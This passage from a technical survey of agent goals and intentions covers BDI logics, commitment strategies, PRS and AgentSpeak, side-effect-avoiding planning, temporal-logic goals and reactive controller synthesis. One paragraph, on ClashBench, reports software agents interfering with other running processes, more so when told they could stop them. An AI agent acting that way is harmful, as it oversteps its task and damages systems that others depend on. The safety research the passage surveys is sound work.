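The first condition is that the agent has the persistent goal. The second, competence, is that the agent is right whenever it believes *p* to be true. The third is that the agent doesn't conclude that *p* is impossible before it drops the goal.

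The proof also assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever, so the agent eventually drops the goal. By the definition of a persistent goal, it must by then believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. The third condition rules out the belief that *p* will never be true, so the agent believes *p*. Because the agent is competent about *p*, this belief is true.

No step of this proof refers to an action. Munindar Singh exploited this omission in a critique that Creel summarises. In his example, Singh adopts the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. He judges correctly whether Kohl is there and never believes that the ascent is impossible. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if Singh does nothing and Kohl doesn't know about the goal.

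The proof is valid, but its assumptions rule out every end to the pursuit except success. A robot's designer cannot make them all true. If the program has a time limit, the robot may drop the goal while still believing that it can succeed, which means the goal was not persistent. Without a time limit, the robot may search for the parcel forever, which violates the assumption that every pursuit ends.

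*Combining Intentions and Know-How*, in which Singh wrote that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence", proves that an agent will achieve *p* if it has a strategy, carrying out the strategy brings about *p*, and the agent knows how to carry it out. Knowing how requires an action whose every possible outcome either completes the strategy or leaves the agent knowing how to continue. A further rule makes the agent perform one such action whenever there is one, so it cannot fail to act because two options are equally good. If the strategy is to swim across a river, someone who can cross only by the bridge lacks the know-how, and someone who can swim but walks away from the bank breaks the rule.

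Singh's know-how resembles one of Schoppers's universal plans, since it provides a next step for every outcome. If the agent drops an intention once it has succeeded, the theorem also implies that the pursuit ends, which Cohen and Levesque had to assume. But Singh concedes that, strictly speaking, nobody knows how to drive to work, because the car may break down or a bridge may collapse. He suggests considering only normal conditions, but he leaves aside the qualification and ramification problems, which one would have to solve to say which conditions are normal. So his theorem depends on a true action model, as the planners' theorems did.

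### Repeated actions and a cafeteria

Two of Singh's other objections concern the definition of intention. The first is that a persistent goal must be something the agent believes to be false. A robot that has just knocked on a door believes that it has just knocked, so it cannot form the intention to knock again. The second involves an agent in a cafeteria with one order for coffee and one for tea. It picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, because that depends on which pot is ready. To serve either drink intentionally, the agent must believe in advance that it will do the whole sequence of actions for that drink. It does not believe this about either drink, so under the definition it serves neither intentionally.

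Creel tried to repair the theory while keeping most of it. In his version, an agent intends an action together with an outcome. A woodcutter can intend the same stroke twice because the second stroke is meant to leave the trunk thinner than the first did. He also distinguished weak intentions from strong ones. An agent with a weak intention is committed to bringing something about by its own actions but may not have a plan. If the intention is strong, the agent also believes that a particular sequence of actions, starting now, will succeed. The cafeteria agent can have weak intentions to serve both drinks, and one of them becomes strong when the agent reaches for a pot.

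Creel replaces the assumption about dropping goals with two others: agents eventually give up every weak intention, and they first turn it into a strong one unless they come to believe the aim is impossible. Success then depends on whether the agent is right about its plan. Wishing for Kohl's ascent no longer implies that it will happen, since the agent would need a plan that works. But an agent that never finds a plan still violates one of the new assumptions, so a designer has to ensure by other means that they hold.

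### The dentist

A patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt. She intends the filling, but hardly anyone would say that she intends the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, it is difficult to keep the two apart. Agents choose only from worlds that they consider possible. If the filling hurts in all of those, it hurts in every chosen world too, and so the pain is a goal:

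GOAL *p* ∧ BEL(*p* → *q*) → GOAL *q*

For the same reason, anything an agent believes is inevitable is also one of its goals, so a robot that expects the sun to rise has the sunrise as a goal.

Cohen and Levesque used persistence to explain why a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and expects it to hurt, is not committed to the pain. If she learns that the dentist will use an anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and does nothing to bring it about, so she was never committed to it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this solution works only if her belief changes. A patient who has no pain beforehand, remains certain that fillings hurt and does get her tooth filled keeps the goal of pain until she feels it. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, she was committed to the pain as well as the filling.

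Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of belief and goal. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, later developed a logic that treats belief, desire and intention (BDI) as three separate attitudes.

### Worlds that branch

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each possible world is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches within a tree represent the agent's choices, and the different trees represent what the agent doesn't know. Decision trees similarly separate the points where a person chooses from those where the outcome depends on chance. If a robot doesn't know whether a door is locked, it considers two trees possible, each with a branch for trying the handle. A condition is *optional* if it holds on at least one path from the present, and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them.

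The agent's beliefs, goals and intentions each have their own set of trees of possible futures. Every tree that the agent considers possible must contain a goal tree, which leaves out the futures the agent doesn't want. Every goal tree must contain an intention tree, which holds the futures to which the agent has committed itself. The agent therefore believes that it can achieve its goals, though it need not believe that it will achieve them.

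The requirements apply in one direction only, so there can be goal trees that lie inside no belief tree. That is how the patient avoids intending the pain:

| Tree | Is the tooth filled? | Does it hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief tree | On some branches | Whenever the tooth is filled |
| Goal tree inside the belief tree | On every branch | Yes |
| Additional goal tree | On every branch | No |

The filling is a goal because it happens in both goal trees, but the pain is not a goal because it is missing from the second. This holds even if the patient will never doubt that fillings hurt, so it resolves the case that was a problem for the earlier theory.

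But the logic only permits the additional tree. It doesn't explain where the tree comes from or give a rule for deciding which consequences an agent intends. The patient can still act on her belief about the pain, and Rao and Georgeff suggest that she might take a strong painkiller with her. A robot has no reason to act on an unwanted consequence unless its designer has supplied one. If its shortest route crosses wet paint, the footprints are a *side effect*, a change that the plan causes but that isn't part of the goal. The robot still damages the floor even if the logic describes the footprints as unintended.

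The trees also distinguish trying from succeeding. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries, since each leaves the world in a different state. In their logic, an agent that intends a single basic action will attempt it, but the environment determines whether it succeeds. This distinction suits robots, because a failed grasp, unlike no attempt, may leave the parcel on the floor.

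### Three commitment strategies

A *commitment strategy* is a rule for when an agent may drop an intention. Rao and Georgeff define three. In the table, *I* stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*), the intention that *p* should come about on every path. The expression *I* U *q* means that *I* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does.

| Strategy | Rule | The agent keeps the intention until |
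|---|---|---|
| Blind | *I* → inevitable (*I* U BEL *p*) | it believes that it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL *p* ∨ ¬BEL optional ◇*p*)) | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL *p* ∨ ¬GOAL optional ◇*p*)) | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose the robot arrives in room A and finds that someone has moved the parcel. What it does next depends on what it learns:

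| News | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is now in room B | Goes to B | Goes to B | Goes to B |
| A van has taken the parcel away for good | Keeps looking | Gives up | Gives up |
| The parcel is in B, but the office no longer wants it | Fetches it | Fetches it | Gives up if it drops the goal |
| A colleague has taken the parcel to the desk | Stops | Stops | Stops |

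In the first row, the robot has to intend the end, a parcel at the desk. If it intended the means, carrying the parcel out of room A, the move would make that intention impossible to fulfil. Rao and Georgeff mention a mixed strategy, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, in which the agent can change its aims but doesn't reconsider a chosen method.

Blind commitment, in the second row, is extreme. Their other axioms imply that an agent believes it can achieve whatever it intends, so as long as the blindly committed robot intends to deliver the parcel, it must keep believing that it can, whatever anyone tells it about the van.

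Single-minded commitment is weaker than its name suggests. The robot believes that delivery is possible only if every tree it considers possible contains a way to deliver the parcel. If it merely suspects that the van took the parcel, at least one of those trees contains no such way, and the axioms require it to abandon the intention. A robot with one of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals would not give up the search until it was sure that delivery was impossible. This difference matters for a robot with imperfect sensors, because it can rarely rule out every reason why a task might be impossible.

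Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, and that it will succeed if all its beliefs are true. The proofs for the other two kinds of agent also assume that the agent keeps believing success is possible or keeps having the goal. All the proofs again assume that every intention eventually ends, so Singh found the results as unsatisfactory as Cohen and Levesque's.

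Rao and Georgeff acknowledge part of this problem, noting that these theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and that the extra premises depend on the world, which the agent does not control. They therefore added a theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and continues to believe, after each one, what it had expected to believe. This condition rules out surprises, so the theorem stops applying to the parcel robot when it opens the door to room A. The proof also ends by applying the earlier theorem, so it still relies on the assumption that intentions end.

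The theorem helps with a puzzle Drew McDermott described in 1982. A hero plans to rescue Little Nell from the railway tracks, concludes that she will therefore be safe, and drops the plan because she no longer needs rescuing. Rao and Georgeff's agent can reason that it will succeed if it acts on its intentions and may fail if it doesn't, so it has no reason to treat the rescue as already accomplished.

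### Bold and cautious agents

The logics describe commitment strategies without showing which one works best. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff compared some in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the points available. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before choosing again, and a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and how long the agent took to plan.

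Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed fast and planning took little time, cautious agents did better because they detected that a hole had gone or that a new one had opened nearby, while bold agents walked on to where a hole had been. The benefit of caution shrank as planning took longer. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that replanned in response to particular events. A bold agent that replanned when its target hole disappeared avoided the most wasteful walks without constantly reconsidering its plan.

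Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Her agents filled holes with tiles and scored more for tiles of the matching shape. They also built stockpiles and had to fetch fuel, which they burned faster the more tiles they carried. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

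The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. Its advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Pollack explains this pattern by two opposing effects that both grow with the rate of change. There are more new options to consider, so ignoring them saves more time, but the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores is a greater loss. She also found that increasing commitment past a certain point did not help, and that reducing it past a certain point did no further harm.

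In both experiments, commitment helped agents when the world changed at a moderate rate, but in Pollack's, caution never did better than commitment. This is probably because her agents had several kinds of goal to compare, so each interruption took longer. Neither simulation included slipping wheels or unreliable cameras. With such faults, a real robot that reconsiders too seldom risks acting on false beliefs as well as missing opportunities.

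### The Procedural Reasoning System on Flakey

Georgeff had worked on a robot with beliefs, goals and intentions before he and Rao published their logic. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) pointed out that most planning systems worked out the entire course of action before starting, to ensure it would reach the goal. Their Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) chose the details as it went along. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes a test on SRI's robot Flakey, which had to find its way around and carry out emergency tasks in an imagined space station.

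PRS keeps a list of beliefs, a list of current goals, a library of procedures that people have written, and a structure of intentions, which are the procedures it has started. Each procedure states which goal or event it responds to and under what conditions. PRS repeats the same cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs and goals.
2. It finds the procedures that respond to them and whose conditions hold.
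3. It chooses one and adds it to the intentions.
4. It carries out one step of an intention. If that step is itself a goal, PRS looks for a procedure for it in the next cycle.

A procedure for fetching the parcel might be to go to the room, pick up the parcel and take it to the desk. The robot can set off without having decided how to open the door, then choose a procedure that fits what it finds there. If an alarm goes off on the way, an emergency procedure can take precedence, and the robot can return to the parcel afterwards. This is an example of what Bratman calls a partial plan, in which the robot commits to an outline and fills in the rest when it needs to.

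In exchange, the robot gives up the guarantee that a sound planner provides by checking the whole plan before the robot moves. PRS may start on an outline that it cannot complete. For example, if the procedure for moving the box starts with picking it up, the robot will pick it up even when the door is closed, and then get stuck.

Flakey's test was easier because its surroundings held few dangers and it had complete and accurate maps. Its success was evidence that a robot could act on partial plans and switch between tasks, but it gave little information about how PRS would cope with false beliefs. According to Creel, the first application of PRS was detecting faults on NASA's Space Shuttle.

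### Goals as conditions

In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language that captures the main features of PRS. This rule is for the parcel:

```
+!at(parcel, desk) : at(parcel, Room)
   <- !at(robot, Room); pick_up(parcel);
      !at(robot, desk); put_down(parcel).
```

The first line makes the rule apply if the agent acquires the goal of having the parcel at the desk and believes that the parcel is in some room. The rest lists the steps, and an exclamation mark before a step makes it a further goal.

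The program uses "at(parcel, desk)" only as a label for finding the rule, although it looks like a description of the desired state. The program treats the goal as achieved once it reaches the end of the list. It doesn't detect whether someone has swapped the parcel for another along the way, and it keeps going if a colleague delivers the parcel first. Shakey's PLANEX could handle both cases, given correct facts about the parcel, because it kept the goal as a condition and checked it after every action. An AgentSpeak agent may also drop the whole intention if a step fails and no other rule applies, even if the goal is still achievable, which single-minded commitment would not allow.

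Researchers call a goal of this sort *procedural*, since it amounts to a request to run a procedure. A *declarative* goal states the condition to achieve, separately from the ways of achieving it. The language CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), from 2002, has a construct that contains both:

Goal( parcel at desk, *deliver*, parcel has left the building )

The first entry is the success condition, the second a program and the third a failure condition. The agent runs the program *deliver* and stops as soon as it believes either condition is true. If the program ends or fails before that, the agent tries again. This is close to a persistent goal. The main difference is that the third entry replaces "believes that *p* will never be true". To work out that *p* will never be true, the agent would have to determine whether any plan exists, which Bylander proved can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.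 CAN avoids this computation by having the programmer specify when to give up. If the parcel is locked in a safe and the programmer didn't include that case in the failure condition, the robot will keep trying to deliver it.

Another language, GOAL, stores an agent's goals as logical conditions and deletes each one when the agent believes it is achieved. Its agents are blindly committed by default, so programmers have to add rules for dropping goals for other reasons. In all these languages the agent checks its conditions against its beliefs, so it can still end a task too early if it mistakes one parcel for another in its camera images.

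### From logic to program

An agent in either Cohen and Levesque's logic or Rao and Georgeff's believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. No robot could compute all of these. Both logics also define goals using sets of infinitely long histories or trees. A program like PRS has lists of facts and procedures instead, and somebody has to specify which worlds those lists represent. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's situated automata offered one way to do this for beliefs, by proving what each internal state indicates about the agent's surroundings.

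In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter on distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish two uses for a logic of belief, goal and intention. An agent can reason with the logic, which must then be simple enough to give quick answers. A designer can also use it to specify and check the agent from outside, but this requires a language rich enough to describe everything the agent might do. Singh and his coauthors think it is generally infeasible for one language to serve both purposes. They explain that practical systems came from simplifying the logics until a computer could run them.

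After such cuts, it is unclear how much of the original theory a program still satisfies. This question can be answered for AgentSpeak because its definition specifies exactly what the agent does in each cycle. Rafael Bordini and Álvaro Moreira used this definition to prove in 2004 that AgentSpeak agents satisfy some, but not all, of the principles that connect belief, desire and intention in BDI logics. For example, Rao and Georgeff require an agent's intentions to be consistent. AgentSpeak does not check for this, so an agent can alternate between pursuing an intention to open a door and another to close it. Other researchers developed ways to check whether individual agent programs satisfy formulas about beliefs and goals.

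Creel started with his version of Cohen and Levesque's theory and wrote a small agent to fit it. He tried the agent on the cafeteria and on the story of Little Nell. He also cites two larger systems that drew on the original theory: Nicholas Jennings's industrial robotics application and STEAM, Milind Tambe's program for teams of agents. Both used an extension of the theory to intentions that several agents share.

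Some agent languages reintroduced planning. CANPLAN, a 2006 extension of CAN, has a command that makes the agent search through its procedures before it acts. If the agent uses this command for the box and the door, and its action model is right, it discovers in advance that it will fail if it picks up the box first. Programmers can reserve the search for steps that the robot cannot undo and let the robot choose the others as it acts.

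## Goals about safety, time and uncertain outcomes, 1994–2026

An agent that plans ahead can avoid getting stuck, but even a sound planner may reach its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as by crossing wet paint or leaving the door of a cold store open. In the 1990s, researchers began looking for ways to specify what a robot should leave alone while it pursues a goal. Others replaced the goal with conditions on everything the robot does, including how it responds when an action goes wrong or another agent interferes.

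### Conditions that a plan must not disturb

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also describe a program that is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. Both systems do exactly what their users asked. The paper's title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not harm people, even if ordered to.

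Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of condition to classical planning. The stricter one is dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical formula. A plan satisfies it if no action makes *C* false for anything for which it was true at the start. To protect the documents, a user could write

dont-disturb( OnTape(*f*) ∨ OnDisk(*f*) )

which means that no document may disappear from both places. This is weaker than requiring every document to exist somewhere at all times. If one was already missing when the program started, the program has no duty to recover it. The weaker form also has a practical advantage, because such conditions can never contradict one another. A program that does nothing satisfies all of them.

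The planner enforces the conditions in much the same way that TWEAK dealt with clobberers. Before it adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition. If an effect could violate a condition, the planner has four possible repairs:

| Repair | When the planner can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The document was not on the disk anyway |
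| Confront | The effect occurs only in some circumstances | Moving a bucket wets the floor only if the bucket is full, so the robot empties it first |
| Evade | Another part of the condition can be made true | The program copies the document to tape, then deletes it |
| Refuse | Always | The planner leaves out the deletion and looks for another way to free space |

The first two repairs don't work for a document that exists only on the disk, because the document is there and deleting it always removes it. The planner must archive the document or leave it alone. If neither option frees enough space, the planner has to disobey the order, because dont-disturb conditions take priority over goals.

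The check takes little computation, proportional to the number of effects times the number of parts in the condition. The conditions can shorten the search by ruling out actions, but they can also force the planner to look much further for a safe plan, or to search forever when there is none.

### Cleaning up afterwards

A dont-disturb condition on the closed door of the cold store would prevent the robot from delivering the box. The owner wants the robot to close the door again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni's second condition, restore(*C*), requires whatever was true at the start to be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise. It ranks below the goal, so a planner that cannot find a plan satisfying both will return one that achieves the goal without meeting the restore condition.

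The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan has disturbed and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. Clean-up can make new messes. If wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, the planner can add a step to sweep them up or have the robot catch them as they fall.

This procedure can fail to find a tidy plan that exists. If the robot can open the door by turning the handle or by breaking the lock, the planner might choose to break the lock in the first phase, and then no clean-up step can undo the damage. The planner could go back and try other plans for the goal, but in the worst case it would have to search through all of them. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, mainly, they believe, because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible.

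Weld and Etzioni did not resolve how a robot should avoid other kinds of harm. Making an omelette uses up eggs that no robot can restore, so a robot may need a limit on what it consumes, and finding the plan that uses the least can mean examining every plan. Asimov's rule also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. A robot could apply its conditions to what people do, but it would not know their goals and might tidy up while someone was still working. They expected users to find such a robot "extremely annoying".

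### What others can still do

Both conditions require a person to name the facts worth protecting. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues looked for a more general measure of harm. The simplest counts the facts a plan changes beyond those the goal requires. But it gives a moved chair the same weight as a broken vase, so they also measured harm by what other agents can no longer do.

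A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the way in which the other agent was going to reach its goal no longer works, even if another way does. To compare plans, the designer lists pairs of a possible goal *G* and an agent *i*, and gives each pair a weight *w*. The score of a plan is

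Σ *w*(*G*, *i*) over all pairs for which agent *i* can no longer reach *G*

and lower is better. If the weights are the probabilities that agent *i* will act next and want *G*, the score is the probability that the plan has blocked the next agent.

In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory through a landscape with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and the animals cannot enter oily squares. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon a fountain. A plan that takes the direct route blocks all three goals and scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans well blocks only the beaver's route to the wood and scores 1. That plan still has two policy side effects, because the raccoon can reach the fountain but not along the path it would have taken.

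An ordinary cost-minimizing planner can find such plans if the problem is first translated. To minimize changed facts, the translated problem makes the planner check off every fact after the robot reaches its goal. Each changed fact adds 1 to the plan's cost and unchanged facts add nothing, so the lowest-cost plan changes the fewest facts. The translation for goal side effects is more elaborate. After the robot has finished, the planner stores a copy of the state and then plans for each of the other agents in turn. It either finds a way to reach that agent's goal or adds the pair's weight to the cost, and then returns to the stored state.

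Klassen and colleagues tried this on 12 small problems. Three of them show how differently the measures behave:

| Problem | Measure | Ordinary plan | Plan with fewest changed facts | Plan with fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | Goals blocked | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| | Planning time (seconds) | 0.5 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Painting floor tiles | Goals blocked | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Planning time (seconds) | 0.5 | 16.9 | 56.4 |
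| Moving goods in a depot | Goals blocked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Planning time (seconds) | 0.4 | 7.0 | 16.2 |

In the truck problem, minimizing change reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 but did not help the animals. In the floor problem, it reduced the number from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimizing change is therefore not a reliable way to avoid harm. However, the ordinary plan blocked no goals in 7 of the 12 problems, so the more computationally demanding methods could not reduce the number of blocked goals in those problems.

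The scores measure only what others, acting one at a time, can do immediately after the robot has finished. Two robots might each park a trolley in a corridor that has enough room for one trolley but is blocked by two. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with cases like this. Each agent has a model that is sufficient for its own task but omits joint effects, and a supervising program penalizes agents when their combined actions cause harm.

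Researchers who train agents with numerical rewards have developed similar measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarizes two. *Relative reachability* penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach certain states. *Attainable utility preservation* penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other rewards. Both protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of people or other robots. As Klassen and colleagues point out, a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still use the tool, but a shorter robot cannot. The 2026 paper builds on attainable utility preservation. Its method adjusts the size of the penalty during operation rather than fixing it in advance, which guarantees a limit on how often the agent violates the safety requirement.

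Asking an agent to be careful is much less reliable than building the condition into a planner. *ClashBench* (2026) tested software agents on tasks in a computing environment shared with other running programs. Asking the agents to avoid affecting existing processes reduced two measures of harmful interference by about 7 and 6 percentage points. Telling them they had permission to stop other processes raised the same measures by about 8 and 6 points. The agents could still choose any action after reading the request, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner cannot return a plan that violates a condition.

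### Deciding what counts as harm

In all these methods, someone must decide what the robot should protect. Users write the conditions in Weld and Etzioni's method, and the designer lists the goals and weights in Klassen and colleagues' method. A robot can also protect only what its model can represent. If the model has no fact for whether the vase is whole, neither a condition nor a count will protect it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that every model of a complex setting is bound to be incomplete, whether people write it or a machine learns it.

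*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a robot planner whose safety reasoning relies on knowledge that experts have audited, but acknowledges that an omission in that knowledge could still lead to catastrophic failure. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting a list of goals might disrupt its surroundings more than it otherwise would, and so block goals that are not on the list.

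Instead of listing what the robot must protect, a designer might tell it to keep the world as close as possible to its starting state. This is reasonable in classical planning, where nothing changes unless the robot acts. In an occupied building, though, the robot would have a reason to move the chairs back whenever people rearranged them. Even an incomplete list protects the things on it, provided the action model is right about them. A list makes the most sense for harms that are easy to name and hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a document.

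### Goals that extend over time

A dont-disturb condition applies to every step of a plan, and many robots need goals that do the same. A delivery robot in an office has no final state to reach. Its owner may want it to stay off the stairs, keep visiting rooms A and B, and answer every call. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can express all three with the signs □ (from now on) and ◇ (now or later):

| Requirement | Formula |
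|---|---|
| Never use the stairs | □¬stairs |
| Visit rooms A and B again and again | □◇A ∧ □◇B |
| Answer every call | □(call → ◇answer) |

Such a formula is true or false of an endless sequence of states. □◇A means that at every moment a visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot must visit A infinitely often. With the signs reversed, ◇□A means that the robot eventually enters A and stays there forever, which would rule out any further visits to B. If the owner wants only one visit to each room, with A first, ◇(A ∧ ◇B) is enough. The language has two more signs. ○*p* means that *p* is true at the next step, and U again means "until", except that in *p* U *q*, *q* must eventually become true.

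A robot breaks the rule about the stairs at a particular moment, but there is no moment at which it breaks the rule about calls, because it may still answer a call it has ignored for a year. *Metric temporal logic* solves this by adding time limits. Hofmann uses it to connect a robot's abstract actions with the timing requirements of its hardware. One of Hofmann's examples is the requirement that a robot never hold a heavy object for more than ten seconds, which could overload its arm.

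An endless task can have a finite plan if there are finitely many states, because the robot can follow a path into a loop and repeat the loop forever. To plan endless visits to rooms A and B, a planner can add a note to each state that records which room the robot must visit next. If the robot can be in A, B or the corridor between them, there are six combinations of place and note. The planner looks for a loop in which the note changes from A to B and back, and finds one that runs from A through the corridor to B and returns the same way. Formulas for other tasks need longer notes, and the number of possible notes can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

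Planners can do this search with *model checkers*, programs that test whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. The user describes the robot's possible movements and has the checker test the claim that no run achieves the goal. If a run does achieve it, the checker returns that run as a counterexample, and the run is a plan. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, divided the robot's surroundings into regions and used model-checking tools to find a sequence of regions satisfying the formula. They then converted the sequence into continuous movement that provably satisfies the same formula. In a later paper with Antoine Girard, they note that such goals are more expressive but make planning less efficient.

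### Preferences

Version 3 of the planning language PDDL, which Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed for the 2006 planning competition, brought some of this logic to ordinary planners. A problem file can now contain conditions on the whole course of a plan, and it can mark some of them as preferences:

```
(:constraints (and
  (always (not (at robot stairs)))
  (preference clean-floor
    (always (clean hall)))))
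(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time)
     (* 10 (is-violated clean-floor))))
```

A PDDL3 file can forbid the stairs in every plan and set a penalty for dirtying the hall equal to ten units of time. The best plan then dirties the hall only if a detour would add more than ten units. Such preferences allow trade-offs that Weld and Etzioni's fixed ranking excludes, but someone has to decide how much time a clean floor is worth. PDDL3 plans are finite, so a file can require the robot to visit room A but not to keep returning there forever.

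Even simple conditions on the course of a plan can make planning harder, because the search may reach a state from which every continuation violates them. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. One of its techniques learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, and another uses simplified versions of the problem to recognise such states in advance. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than translating the condition into an ordinary planning problem or discarding only the states in which it was already true.

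### Actions with several outcomes

Temporal formulas describe what the robot should do, but the loop between rooms A and B works only if each movement has the expected result. In Hofmann's example, a robot drops an object on the floor and cannot pick things up from there, so the program that controls the arm cannot recover. The planner has to account for this possibility in advance.

Suppose a parcel is on a table and the robot has to get it into its gripper. It has these actions:

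| Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Snatch the parcel | In the gripper, or on the floor out of reach |
| Grasp the parcel carefully | In the gripper, or still on the table |
| Slide the parcel onto a tray | At the left end of the tray, or at the right end |
| Lift from the left end; lift from the right end | In the gripper |

The robot can see which outcome has occurred, so a solution is a policy. In 2003, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues gave standard definitions of three kinds of solution.

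A *weak* plan reaches the goal if the robot is lucky. Snatching the parcel is a weak plan, and if it fails, the robot can no longer reach the goal. A classical planner can find weak plans by treating each possible outcome of an action as a separate action that the robot can choose.

A *strong* plan reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps, whichever of the possible outcomes each action has. For example, the robot slides the parcel onto the tray, looks where it has landed, and lifts it from that end, which always takes two steps.

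A *strong cyclic* plan may repeat steps, but the goal remains reachable from every situation the plan can lead to. An example is grasping carefully until the parcel is in the gripper. If the robot had no tray, this would be the best plan available, since no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough.

The strong cyclic plan reaches the goal only under the assumption of *fairness*. Fairness means that if the robot does an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often, so the parcel cannot keep slipping forever. Fairness holds with probability 1 if each attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. If that chance is one half, the robot will fail ten times in a row in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

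The fairness assumption fails if the slips have a lasting cause, such as glue holding the parcel to the table or oil covering the gripper. The model then treats two different situations as one state, and the robot repeats an action that cannot work. The assumption also fails when there is an opponent. The baby in Schoppers's example might take the block away every time. A strong plan doesn't need the assumption, but it does need a model that lists every outcome. If the parcel can also fall off the tray and the model omits this, the strong plan can fail too.

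### Controllers that win a game

People can call the delivery robot at any time, so it needs a controller that reacts to calls rather than a loop planned in advance. *Reactive synthesis* constructs such a controller automatically from the robot's specification. It treats the task as an endless game in which the environment makes a move, such as a call or a person stepping into the corridor, and the robot then makes its own. The robot wins if the entire sequence of moves satisfies the formula. A strategy that wins against every possible sequence of moves by the environment is a correct controller.

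A program solves the game by working backwards from the states in which the robot is in room A. It adds every state from which the robot can enter this set on its next turn, whatever the environment does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The resulting set contains every state from which the robot can force a visit to A. If the robot must visit A again and again, the program then discards the states in A from which the robot cannot force another visit, and repeats the whole calculation with the remaining states in A until there are none to discard.

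For LTL in general, the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as fast as the number of policies in Ginsberg's argument against universal plans. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, therefore used a restricted part of LTL called *generalized reactivity(1)*, or GR(1). A specification in this form is an implication:

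assumptions about the environment → requirements on the robot

Each side may contain conditions on the starting state, rules about what can happen from one step to the next, and things that must happen again and again. Neither side can contain ◇□A, but the rule about calls fits once the designer adds a fact that records whether a call is waiting and requires that, again and again, no call is waiting.

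With this restriction, synthesis takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of states, which can still grow exponentially with the number of facts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' program took a few seconds to produce a controller with a few hundred states and about an hour for one with 50,000. *Efficient reactive controller synthesis for a fragment of linear temporal logic* (2013) presents another restricted language that avoids the doubly exponential cost. Time limits make the problem harder. Hofmann proved that a program can always determine whether a suitable controller exists in his timed setting, but his method scaled poorly, so he developed a faster one that relies on simplifying assumptions.

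In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' first example, a robot looks for a character called Nemo in 4 of 12 regions. When it finds him, it must stay there with its camera on, and when he disappears it must resume the search. One of the requirements is

□◇(region 1 ∨ Nemo seen)

which makes the robot return to region 1 again and again unless it keeps seeing Nemo. The specification assumes that the robot can see Nemo only in the four regions it searches. It does not assume that Nemo is there at all, and if he isn't, the robot searches forever, which is correct behaviour.

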